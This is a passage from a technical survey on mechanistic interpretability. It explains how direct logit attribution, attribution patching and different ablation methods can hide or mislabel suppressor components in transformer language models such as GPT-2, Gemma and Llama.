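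Removing more than two logits of apparent support therefore made almost no difference. The study points to redundancy, since about 15 late layers in Phi write towards the same sign and the median lead in determinants is 17.8 logits. But redundancy alone doesn't explain the gap, because removing one of many equal contributions should still lower the sum by that amount. Later components or the final normalization must have compensated for the rest of the loss.

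Other cases are milder. In Qwen, head 44 in layer 77 had the highest score of any head on determinants, +0.36. Replacing its output with an average lowered the readout by 0.17, so DLA got the sign right but overstated the effect by about a factor of two. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components that together supplied 80% of the positive direct effect. Total effects were only loosely related to direct effects, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers suspected that later parts of the model weaken logits that are too strong, but didn't test this.

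A large contribution may also have little to do with the task. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studied questions whose answer lies in one passage of a long text. It ranked heads by how much of their contribution to the answer's logit came from that passage. Heads at the bottom also made large contributions to the answer's logit, but from outside the passage. Over 800 test trials, replacing the top heads' outputs with averages made the answers much worse, while doing the same to the bottom heads did no more harm than removing random heads. The test measured how much the model's written answer overlapped with the reference, so it would miss a drop in the logit that was too small to change the answer.

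### Small scores with real effects

Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives a score of zero to anything at an earlier position in the text, and it can give a score of nearly zero to heads that affect the output through later layers.

DLA can miss both promoters and suppressors, as Gemma's late heads show. On integration by parts, the strongest head had a DLA of only −0.01. Yet on new problems, zeroing head 5 in layer 60 lowered the readout by 0.45, while zeroing head 4 in the same layer raised it by 0.51. Judged by total effect, head 5 promotes the written sign and head 4 suppresses it. The study had labelled heads "pushers" and "correctors" from their DLA, and it acknowledges that Gemma's labels came from ranking values that were practically zero.

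The effects of removing pushers and removing correctors also partly cancelled. On the first batch of problems, zeroing all the pushers lowered the readout by 1.64 and zeroing the correctors raised it by 1.85. Zeroing the pushers along with a corrector lowered it by only 0.54. A researcher relying on DLA would have had no reason to test these heads.

Chinchilla has a similar head, number 18 in layer 24. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the final position, where later heads use it to find the correct letter. Its total effect is large, and nearly all of that effect passes through those later heads.

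### Clean-up that looks like suppression

A negative score can also come from a component that clears away information the model no longer needs. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through layer 1. In layer 2, six of the eight attention heads write in the opposite direction and remove most of it.

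To measure this, the researchers used a projection ratio, which gives the amount of vector $b$ that is present in vector $a$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

With the residual stream as $a$ and L0H2's output as $b$, the ratio is about 1 after the head writes and 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. The six erasing heads remove a median of 90.7% of that output, and they do so by reading it from the stream. When the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from what those heads copy, but left it in the stream, the ratio after layer 2 was 0.91.

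DLA scores the writer and the erasers separately, so both can receive large scores with opposite signs. Over 30 samples of training text, the researchers compared L0H2's contribution to the difference between the top two predictions with the part of the erasers' contribution that came from reading L0H2's output. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the erasers cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

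They then built prompts on which DLA scores are misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and L0H2 has a sizeable positive DLA for "bottom" over "top". But the head's output happens to favour "bottom" whatever the text is about. Its score hardly changed when the researchers fed it 300 random, unrelated inputs instead, so the score isn't evidence that the head helps to work out the answer. Four other heads with high scores on these prompts lost much of their apparent contribution under the same test.

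Ablating the erasers alone won't distinguish them from real suppressors. Suppose the writer contributes +1.0 to the readout and the erasers contribute −0.9. If we remove only the erasers, the readout rises by 0.9, just as it would if they were real suppressors. If we remove the writer, the erasers have nothing to erase and the readout falls by only 0.1. To tell the difference, we can remove the writer's output from the erasers' input and check whether their negative scores disappear. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small also responds to what earlier components wrote, but in its case they wrote a prediction that would otherwise reach the logits.

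Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different right answers, so that a fixed output averages out, and adding activation patching, which is ablation with values from another input. Their evidence comes from one head in one very small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is in larger ones. Scores that don't depend on the task also occur elsewhere. Chen and colleagues start from DLA and pass the credit back to the earlier components that fed each head. In GPT-2 small, components in layer 0 received high credit both on IOI prompts and on similar prompts with no repeated name, and so no IOI task. Known members of the IOI circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the credited inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the prompts without a repeated name. Scoring prompts without the task is an easy way to find components that contribute the same amount whether or not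 the task is present.

### Estimating the total effect from a gradient

Ablation captures the indirect effects that DLA misses, but each component needs its own run. Testing every neuron in Chinchilla separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the readout changes as each number in a component's output changes. If $a$ is the component's output on the original prompt and $a'$ is its output on another prompt, the estimated ablation shift is

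$$\hat I = (a' - a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial a}.$$

Two forward runs give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The full gradient includes the indirect routes through later components. If we blocked those routes and held the normalization scale fixed, this estimate would equal the component's DLA on the second prompt minus its DLA on the first.

The sign of the estimate depends on the direction of the patch and on the readout. In the formula above, the replacement goes into the original run, so a promoter usually gets a negative estimate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) patches original activations into the run on the altered prompt, so a component that restores the answer gets a positive estimate. Kramár and colleagues use the loss as their readout, which also reverses the sign because the loss rises when the right answer becomes less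 likely.

The method assumes that the readout changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways this assumption makes the method miss important components. One is saturation. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change would move the attention elsewhere. They fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

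Gradient estimates can also be wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose removing a head lowers the readout by 1.0 directly and raises it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true shift of −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated shift is −0.01, a tenth of its true size. With a 20% overestimate, it is +0.08, and the head looks like a suppressor even though it is a promoter.

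Kramár and colleagues saw this kind of failure in Pythia-12B when they tested individual neurons on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. Of the three worst misses that their correction repaired, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. Their correction, GradDrop, recomputes the gradient once for each layer with the routes through that layer blocked. At least some of these versions should break the cancellation. It then averages the absolute values:

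$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell\big|,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. This finds components that the plain estimate misses, but it discards the sign. Kramár and colleagues wanted only the size of each effect, and even their basic score takes absolute values before averaging over prompts. Someone looking for suppressors has to keep the signed estimates as well, or recover the sign by patching.

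Later work concentrates on the error itself. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds the next term of the expansion:

$$\Delta R = \nabla R\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder}, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the readout. The paper finds that this quadratic term makes up most of the error, and it can be computed without building $H$ in full. When the first term is close to zero because its parts cancel, the second can decide the sign. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) takes a different approach and learns the pattern of errors from a small number of real patches. It warns that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a circuit built from them will work when the rest of the network is ablated.

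Attribution patching can also get the sign wrong in practice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with the effects measured by actual patching in models that control robots from images and written commands. In one of them, π0.5, the two had a correlation of only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. When the direction named in a command was changed, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but actual patching gave a negative one. The patches replaced the outputs of whole layers, where Kramár and colleagues had expected the straight-line assumption to be less reliable than for single heads or neurons.

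### Choosing what to test

DLA and attribution patching take little enough compute to cover the whole network, but they are wrong often enough that their scores should only be used to choose which components to test by intervention. Kramár and colleagues patch components one at a time, starting with those whose estimates have the largest absolute value. This removes components that the estimate overrated, but it never reaches those that the estimate put near zero. To look for these, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

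*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* first shortlists 192 of Pythia-410M's 384 heads by score, a large enough share that heads the score underrates can still be included. It then ablates or patches the shortlisted heads one at a time to select 48, and tests combinations of up to 12 of those. The sign-errors study tested heads from both ends of its ranking and added a middle-ranked head from each layer as a control.

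A shortlist for finding suppressors should include the components with the most negative and most positive scores, as well as some heads with scores near zero. If the score and the ablation give opposite signs for a component's effect, both results are worth reporting, because a head can directly lower the answer's logit and still raise it through later layers. A negative score alone makes a component only a candidate suppressor.

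## Choosing what to rank: absolute size, net share or promoters only

A shortlist for testing can take components from both ends of a signed ranking. A claim about which components matter most needs a single order, and that order can decide whether an ablation appears to do anything. Suppose six components contribute directly to the readout:

| Component | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
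| Contribution | +3 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

The promoters add 6.5 logits and the suppressors subtract 4.5, which leaves a readout of 2. The top four components by absolute size are a, e, b and f. Together they add 5 logits and subtract 4.5, so removing all four should lower the readout by only 0.5.

| Components removed | Change in readout | Readout afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Top four by absolute size (a, e, b, f) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
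| Four promoters (a, b, c, d) | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Two suppressors (e, f) | +4.5 | 6.5 |

Removing the promoters reverses the answer, and removing the suppressors more than triples the readout. A researcher who ran only the first test would see neither effect and might conclude that the four largest components barely matter.

These figures are linear predictions, which assume that the remaining components and the normalization scale don't change after a removal. In real networks they do change, and in Oskin's experiments the actual effect was well below the linear prediction. But the near-zero result in the first row follows from addition alone, without any such change.

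### Three totals behind "90% of the prediction"

Researchers often report how many components account for 90% of a prediction. If $s_c$ is the signed contribution of component $c$, the 90% can refer to the net total $N$, the positive part $P$ or the absolute total $T$:

$$N = \sum_c s_c, \qquad P = \sum_c \max(s_c, 0), \qquad T = \sum_c |s_c|.$$

For $N$ and $P$, one adds up contributions from the most positive downwards until the sum reaches 90% of the total. For $T$, one adds up absolute values from the largest downwards. The six components give three different counts:

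| Total | Value | 90% of it | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 2 | 1.8 | 1 (a) |
| Positive part | 6.5 | 5.85 | 3 (a, b, c) |
| Absolute | 11 | 9.9 | 5 (all but d) |

All three counts are arithmetically correct, but "90%" means something different in each. A component's share of the net can exceed 100%. Component a contributes 150% of the net, b contributes 100% and f contributes −100%, so b alone would also "account for 90% of the prediction". Promoters' shares of the positive part add up to 100%, but the positive part is what the readout would be if the suppressors contributed nothing. The absolute total measures how much the components push in either direction, and doesn't correspond to any output of the model.

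### How far the counts diverge

Oskin compared the three totals on a newly trained model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, using 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%. The 46,080 components are again neurons and attention channels.

| Total | Median number of components for 90% | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive part | 11,974 | 26% |
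| Absolute | 23,971 | 52% |

The predictions and the scores are the same in every row. The count against the absolute total is 452 times the count against the net because the contributions cancel so heavily. In this model, the opposing contributions add up to about 20 times the net at the median. Across the 18 models in the study, the median is 7 times the net. (The paper's abstract instead compares the opposition with "the mass carrying" the token. That can't mean all of the support, because opposition seven times as large as the support would make the net negative.)

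Models trained by other organizations show the same gap:

| Model | Components for 90% of the net | Components for 90% of the absolute total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 106 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 264 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 590 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 1,102 |

The choice of total also affects comparisons between models. GPT-2 and OPT are about the same size, but GPT-2's count is 2.6 times OPT's when measured against the net total and 6.5 times when measured against the absolute total. OPT is the only one of the twelve outside models that uses ReLU in its neurons, which sets negative inputs to zero, and its contributions cancel the least. A ReLU model that Oskin trained also had unusually little cancellation, but its attention heads also differed from the standard design.

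Changing the 90% threshold matters much less. In the five models where Oskin tried other values, the net count at 80% was about four fifths of the count at 90%, and the count at 99% was at most a quarter higher than at 90%. The choice of unit matters more than the threshold, since counting each attention head as one component, instead of as 64 channels, cuts the median from 53 to 24. Confident predictions also need fewer components than uncertain ones, so counts from two studies are comparable only if both used the same unit and a similar range of confidence.

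Researchers often rank components or paths by absolute value. Oskin notes that Ameisen and colleagues rank paths by absolute weight in their attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through learned features. Some circuit benchmarks also use absolute scores. Ranking this way would put Wang's "cancellers" on a list of important in-context learning heads without showing that they oppose the answer.

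### Why a low net count doesn't show a small circuit

Oskin argues that a few dozen components are responsible for a prediction, and that most of the cancelling contributions come from the network moving and organizing information. The net count alone can't establish this, because strong cancellation makes the net total small, and a few components are enough to reach a small total.

Imagine three models with 1,000 components each, where every component contributes either +0.1 or −0.1:

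| Promoters | Suppressors | Net | Components for 90% of the net | Components for 90% of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 20 | 180 | 900 |
| 510 | 490 | 2 | 18 | 900 |
| 505 | 495 | 1 | 9 | 900 |

All components in these models are equally strong, so any nine of the last model's 505 promoters would do. The count has fallen from 180 to 9 only because the promoters and suppressors come closer to cancelling out.

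Oskin's model is not like this, but the comparison helps in reading the figure of 53. If the opposition is 20 times the net, the support must be 21 times the net. The 53 components supply 0.9 times the net, which is only about 4% of the support, so saying that they provide most of the push towards the answer would be misleading. The other 96% comes from thousands of weaker promoters and offsets the opposition.

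Still, if about half of all components are promoters, the average member of the 53 is about 19 times as strong as the average promoter. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different predictions. So the model has some unusually strong promoters as well as a large, nearly balanced background.

A net count can also drop sharply for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Oskin trained the same model from several random starting points. In one otherwise normal copy, four attention channels in layer 1 wrote almost exactly the same large values at every position, and these constants dominated the sum. On the pairs of positions that Oskin used to look for "not this token" circuits, the net count was one or two components, and the net was negative in 39% of pairs. Subtracting each component's average output raised the count to 94 and cut the share of negative nets to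 3%. Another copy trained so badly that Oskin excluded it from the results. Its net count was exactly 1, which, taken at face value, would mean that the worst model in the study had the simplest circuits.

Constant outputs account for much of the cancellation in the main model too. About three quarters of both the support and the opposition comes from the components' average outputs, and the rest varies with the text. The averages account for about half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the Gemma and Qwen models that Oskin tested. Subtracting them in these models left the net counts in the tens and didn't change Oskin's conclusions, but it is a quick check when a count looks surprisingly low.

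When the net is zero or negative, 90% of it has no useful meaning. Even a small positive net can cause errors that build up if a method divides by it repeatedly. Oskin cites Chen and colleagues, who passed credit back through many layers and found that dividing by the signed total at each step made their ranking no better than chance. They fixed this by keeping the divisor at or above a set fraction of the absolute total. Oskin's count uses only one sum per prediction, so errors can't build up this way.

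### Testing the rankings by removal

Showing that a few components matter requires interventions. Oskin removed the top 4, 16 and 64 components under three rankings and measured the specificity of each removal. Specificity is the drop in the predicted token's logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits. A high value means the removal lowered the predicted token's logit by more than it typically changed the others.

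| Ranking | Top 4 | Top 16 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Size of activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking does best at every size. It was almost bound to beat the absolute ranking, which includes suppressors, because removing suppressors raises the predicted token's logit. But the gap is much smaller than in the six-component example, so the top of Oskin's absolute ranking must have contained more support than opposition. The signed ranking's lead over the activation-size ranking is more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. Ranking by activation size picks components with large outputs, and removing them disturbs the whole distribution.

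This test supports keeping the sign when ordering components, but it can't show whether a percentage should refer to the net or to the positive part. Both methods rank components from the most positive down, so they give the same top 4, 16 and 64 and differ only in how many components they include to reach a given percentage.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) got a less clear result from a different kind of model, a classifier that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. They scored each attention head by its signed push towards "attack", by the unsigned size of its contribution to its layer, and by a product of the two. For each score, they then removed the six heads it ranked as dominant. The table shows how far this lowered F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed attacks and false alarms, from a starting value of about 0.91.

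| Prompts used to choose the heads | Combined score | Signed push | Contribution size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the classifier caught | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Harmless prompts it passed | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The differences are small. Size alone never does best, but neither the combined score nor the signed push does best both times. The second row shows why the direction of an effect needs checking. Removing the six heads with the dominant signed push on harmless prompts made the classifier correctly detect 273 fewer attacks and correctly label 47 more prompts "harmless". On balance, those heads were supporting the "attack" label, even though the researchers had chosen them using harmless prompts. Bouger and colleagues also point out that a total score near zero can hide strong pushes in opposite directions.

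### How many components a prediction can't lose

To find a necessary set, Oskin removed components cumulatively, in order of signed contribution, until the predicted token changed. This took a median of 13 removals. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components changed at most 5% of predictions at every size tested, whereas removing the top 128 components changed nearly all of them.

Oskin's figure of 13 is a median that excludes the 27% of predictions where the token stayed the same even after every component in the set that makes up 90% of the net was removed. When those predictions are included, the median rises to around 32 removals. In 28% of the cases where Oskin tried every possible cut-off and the token changed, removing further components brought the original token back.

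The random control is also weaker than it looks, because a random set contains roughly equal numbers of promoters and suppressors, and their contributions mostly cancel. It would have given the same result in the imaginary model with 510 promoters and 490 suppressors of equal size, where no component matters more than any other. A stricter control would remove randomly chosen promoters. Oskin's conclusion would probably still hold, because 53 average promoters should supply only about 5% of the net, compared with 90% for the top 53, but the experiment would be easy to run and would remove the doubt.

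### How few components can produce the same token

Oskin also looked for small sets of components that are sufficient for a prediction. The test sets all other neurons and attention channels to zero at the position where the model makes its prediction, and lets the remaining components recompute their outputs. The model processes all other positions normally. If it still predicts the same token, the set is sufficient. The median sufficient set had 8 components, or 0.017% of the model.

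Finding these sets required a search. It starts from the components whose removal changes the prediction and adds the ones that feed them until the model predicts the token again. Then it discards every component that isn't needed for that prediction. Of 150 predictions, Oskin excluded the 12% where the model gives the right token even with every component removed, and the search succeeded on 115 of the rest.

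Keeping only the eight components with the largest signed contributions works on just 7% of predictions. The ranking is therefore a poor way to choose which components to keep, even though it predicts well which removals will hurt. A strong promoter may depend on inputs from components that contribute little to the output directly, and its own output changes when they are removed. Anyone who treats the top of a DLA list as a circuit will usually run into this problem.

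Zeroing the rest of the position also removes the suppressors, which makes sufficiency easier to achieve. In the six-component example, keeping only d leaves a readout of +0.5, which favours the right answer, so d counts as sufficient even though it provides less than 8% of the support and could never outweigh the two suppressors. The actual test is stricter because the token has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary. Random sets of eight failed it on all 115 predictions.

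Oskin ran another check that partly answers the objection. It replaced each layer's output with a prediction from a fixed linear map of the layer's input, instead of zeroing the other components. This presumably restores some of the usual opposition. A simpler search found sets with a median of 18 components this way, compared with 16 when it used zeros. So small sets also work when the other components aren't zeroed.

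The sets aren't unique. When Oskin started from random components, the search still found a sufficient set on 85% of predictions. In about a fifth of cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets had no component in common. So it is accurate to say that eight components can produce the token, but not that the model has one circuit of eight and ignores the rest.

These experiments are better evidence for small circuits than the count of 53, because they measure the effect of changing the model. But they don't show that suppressors are unimportant, because the necessary set contains only promoters by construction and the sufficiency test begins by removing most of the suppressors.

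### Ranking promoters only

Another option is to drop every negative score and rank what remains. This is a sensible way to find components whose removal should hurt the answer, and it avoids the false null result in the six-component example. The list can still be long. In Oskin's model, it took about a quarter of all components to reach 90% of the positive total.

A promoters-only list also doesn't account for the size of the readout. Promoters a, b, c and d alone would give a readout of 6.5, but the actual value is 2. In IOI, the list would leave out heads 10.7 and 11.10, so a circuit built from it would favor the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 small does.

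Much of a token's support isn't specific to that token. In six models, Oskin compared the winning and losing tokens at the paired positions from the "not this token" search. The table gives each token's support as a share of the winner's.

| Token | Net contribution | Positive part |
|---|---|---|
| Token that lost | 63–84% | 94–99% |
| Another token from the fifty most likely | 43–79% | 88–98% |

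The positive part barely distinguishes the winning token from the losing one. The reported overlaps imply that the two tokens share about four to eight of their top sixteen promoters. Removing a shared promoter would lower both logits and might not change which token wins.

Scoring each component by its effect on the difference between the two logits solves part of this problem, because any equal change it makes to both logits cancels out.

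Separate lists of promoters and suppressors keep the information that each of these shortcuts loses. It also helps to report the total support, the total opposition and the net, which are 6.5, 4.5 and 2 logits in the example. From these totals, a reader can see that there are 2.25 logits of opposition for each logit of net support and, using the lists as well, can calculate any of the three percentages.

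Ranking by absolute size is still useful for deciding what to test first. Components e and f are worth testing, but a promoters-only ranking would leave them out.

### A cumulative curve that falls at the end

A plot of the running total shows the opposition between components, which a single count hides. Ranked from most positive to most negative, the six components give running totals of 3, 5, 6, 6.5, 4.5 and 2. The total exceeds its final value at the first component, peaks at more than three times that value, and falls when the suppressors are added.

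*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one behind the IOI paper) contains an early example of such a curve. The team asked chat versions of Llama-2, Meta's open model, to complete a fact truthfully in one word, but forbade a particular word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word could be the right answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000.

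The researchers divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They took each component's output from the run where the right answer was forbidden and inserted it into the final sum of the run where another word was forbidden. The component's score was the resulting drop in the log-odds of the right answer. Because the insertion happened in the final sum, it couldn't affect later components.

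They then inserted the components together, starting with those that lowered the right answer most. The top 35, made up of 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, had as much effect as all 1,057. For the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, the numbers were 36 and 34. Near the end of the ranking, the curve for the 7-billion-parameter model dropped sharply. The researchers hypothesized that the last components work against the suppression.

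The roles here are reversed compared with IOI. The behaviour under study is the suppression of the right answer, so the top 35 components are those that lower the right answer's log-odds, and the opposing components at the end of the curve are those that raise them. If the readout were the right answer's log-odds, the same 35 would count as suppressors.

The figure of 35 is a net count of the components needed for the curve to first reach 100% of the full effect, instead of 90%. If the final drop does come from opposing components, the curve must have risen above the full effect before dropping, so many components after the 35th also contribute to the suppression. The count leaves them out because the opposing components offset their contribution.

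In all three models, inserting components together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, although the two agreed closely for small numbers of components. The insertions could not affect later components, so the difference must come from the final normalization and the conversion to probabilities. Adding up individual scores can therefore mispredict the effect of a large group, even when every score is a measured direct effect.

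The short list wasn't simple to understand either. The highest-ranked head placed 57.1% of its attention on the forbidden word, while another head on the list placed only 0.04% there. The researchers couldn't fully explain what determined where any of the suppressing heads attended.

### Negative scores that don't mark suppressors

The sign of a score separates promoters from suppressors only if it gives the direction of the component's effect on the readout. Some scores compare two parts of a component's contribution, so their sign means something else.

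Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), the method in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, is one of these. It looks for heads that find an answer in one short passage of a long text. Let $\phi_j$ be the head's contribution to the right answer's logit from position $j$. With a passage of $m$ tokens in a text of $n$ tokens, the score for one answer token is

$$S = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{passage}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{n-m}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{passage}} \phi_j.$$

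The fraction scales the contribution from the rest of the text down to the length of the passage. DLA would instead add the contributions from all positions. For a 10-token passage in a text of 1,010 tokens, three imaginary heads show how the two can disagree:

| From the passage | From the rest of the text | LOCOS score | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +3 | −0.02 | +3.01: promoter |
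| 0 | −3 | +0.03 | −3: suppressor |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1: suppressor |

The first head strongly supports the answer but has a negative score, because its support comes from outside the passage. The second opposes the answer but has a positive score. Only the third both has a negative score and suppresses the answer.

In all six models tested in the paper, the 50 lowest-scoring heads had negative scores. The paper interprets these heads as supporting the right answer from elsewhere in the text, which may be true of many of them, but the score can't confirm it. A head that attended to the answer in the passage and lowered its logit, as head 10.7 does with names in IOI, would also have a negative score. It might even rank below the heads that support the answer from elsewhere, because the formula shrinks contributions from outside the passage, dividing them by 249 in a 3,000-token text with a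 12-token passage.

Ablating these heads did little harm, but that doesn't separate the two explanations either, because removing suppressors would also do little harm when the model already answers correctly. Summing the signed $\phi_j$ over all positions for each of these heads would show which ones directly oppose the answer.

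## Setting up the ablation so that suppressors show

Removing a suppressor should give a positive ablation shift. Whether the shift appears depends on what the researcher puts in the component's place, how they measure the output, where in the code they intervene, and what they compare the result with. These choices can hide real suppressors or make helpful components look like suppressors.

### What to put in the component's place

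A transformer has no "off" value for a component, so an ablation has to insert something. Zero is as arbitrary as any other value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out, because nothing makes it neutral for the model. There are four common choices:

| Ablation | What goes in | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | nothing |
| Mean | the component's average output over a set of reference prompts | the part of the output that is the same on every prompt |
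| Resample | the component's output on another prompt | a realistic output, but with information about the wrong prompt |
| Optimal | the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least | whatever a constant can stand in for |

To see what this means for suppressors, imagine a task where the right answer is "yes" on half the prompts and "no" on the other half. Head A lowers the logit of whichever answer is right by 1. Head B lowers the logit of "yes" by 1 on every prompt. When "yes" is right, both heads are suppressors, but not every ablation reveals them:

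| Head | Contribution to "yes" minus "no" | Shift with zero | Shift with the mean over all prompts | Shift with the value from a "no" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

B's average output is the same as its usual output, so mean-ablating B changes nothing. The last column doubles A's shift because on a "no" prompt A lowers "no", which raises "yes" relative to "no".

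Zero ablation therefore measures all of a head's opposition, while mean ablation measures only the part that varies with the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, also separates a head's average from its variation. The average can be the larger part, as it was in the GPT-2-style model that Oskin trained.

The prompts that supply the average matter too. If "yes" were right on every one of them, mean ablation would miss head A as well. In general, suppose the readout direction $u$ is the same on all $n$ prompts and the normalization scale doesn't change. If the mean $\bar v$ comes from those same prompts, the direct shifts average out to

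$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u\cdot(\bar v - v_i) = 0,$$

whatever the component does. There are two ways around this. One is to use prompts with different right answers, so that $u$ varies. The other is to take the mean from prompts where the behaviour is absent, as Wang and colleagues did with their sentences containing three unrelated names.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the readout was the activity of a feature, a direction in the residual stream found by a separate tool called a sparse autoencoder. This feature responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Removing single heads from the same layer changed its activity as follows:

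| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature. Under mean ablation, no head appears to drive it, and the largest change comes from ablating head 2, which seems to suppress the feature.

The zero and mean results are both weak evidence. A head output of exactly zero never occurred in training. The averages came from the same kind of prompts as the test, and the feature is a fixed direction, so the direct effects should largely have cancelled out no matter what head 3 does. Both results would fit a head that raises the feature by a similar amount on every prompt. Averages from sentences without repeated words would make a better test.

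The choice of ablation method often makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with averages. When Oskin removed the strongest promoters, the effects of zero, mean and resample ablation on the same predictions differed by no more than seven percentage points.

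Zero and mean ablation can give different results in GPT-2, which is worrying because the best-known suppressors are in GPT-2 small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed small sets of units from language models and compared the losses in grammatical accuracy under the two methods. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly identical, but in GPT-2 they often differ more.

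Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* why replacements can differ so much. An ablation deletes information about the prompt, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a resampled value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by searching for the constant that keeps the model's predictions on the task closest to the originals.

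For the median component on IOI in GPT-2 small, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resample ablation about 5.6 times as much, and mean ablation about three times as much. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing, because the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

These figures don't separate promoters from suppressors, because "damage" here is the distance from the full model's predictions. Removing a suppressor therefore counts as damage even if it makes the right answer more likely. The optimal constant also tends to preserve a suppressor's usual effect, because it is chosen to match those predictions and the effect is part of them. Anyone who uses optimal ablation to look for suppressors should also record the signed readout.

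Mean ablation can also be too mild to distinguish groups of heads. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating either of two head sets lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper uses zero ablation instead, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

### Choosing the other prompt

Resampling gives the most control over what an ablation removes, because the researcher chooses how the second prompt differs from the first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends it over zero or mean ablation for this reason. But resampling finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts, so swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal components that establish that the answer is a country.

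A suppressor can go undetected in the same way. If we change the second "John" in the IOI sentence to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", and head 10.7 should suppress "John" instead of "Mary". Inserting its new output into the original run should then produce a large positive shift. If we changed "park" to "store" instead, the head would still suppress "Mary", and inserting its output would do almost nothing.

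Some researchers create the second run by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that this can make a head look like a suppressor when it isn't one. They patched in the reverse direction, inserting each head's output from the normal prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, so a promoter raises the readout and a suppressor lowers it.

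When Zhang and Nanda added noise, head 0.10 of GPT-2 small appeared to hurt performance on IOI, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. The negative effect didn't appear when Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for another instead. The noise had largely broken the head's usual attention pattern. It also disturbed the Name Mover Heads, which placed only 0.26 of their attention on the right name, less than half the usual share, and 0.21 on the wrong one.

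### Probability, KL divergence and accuracy

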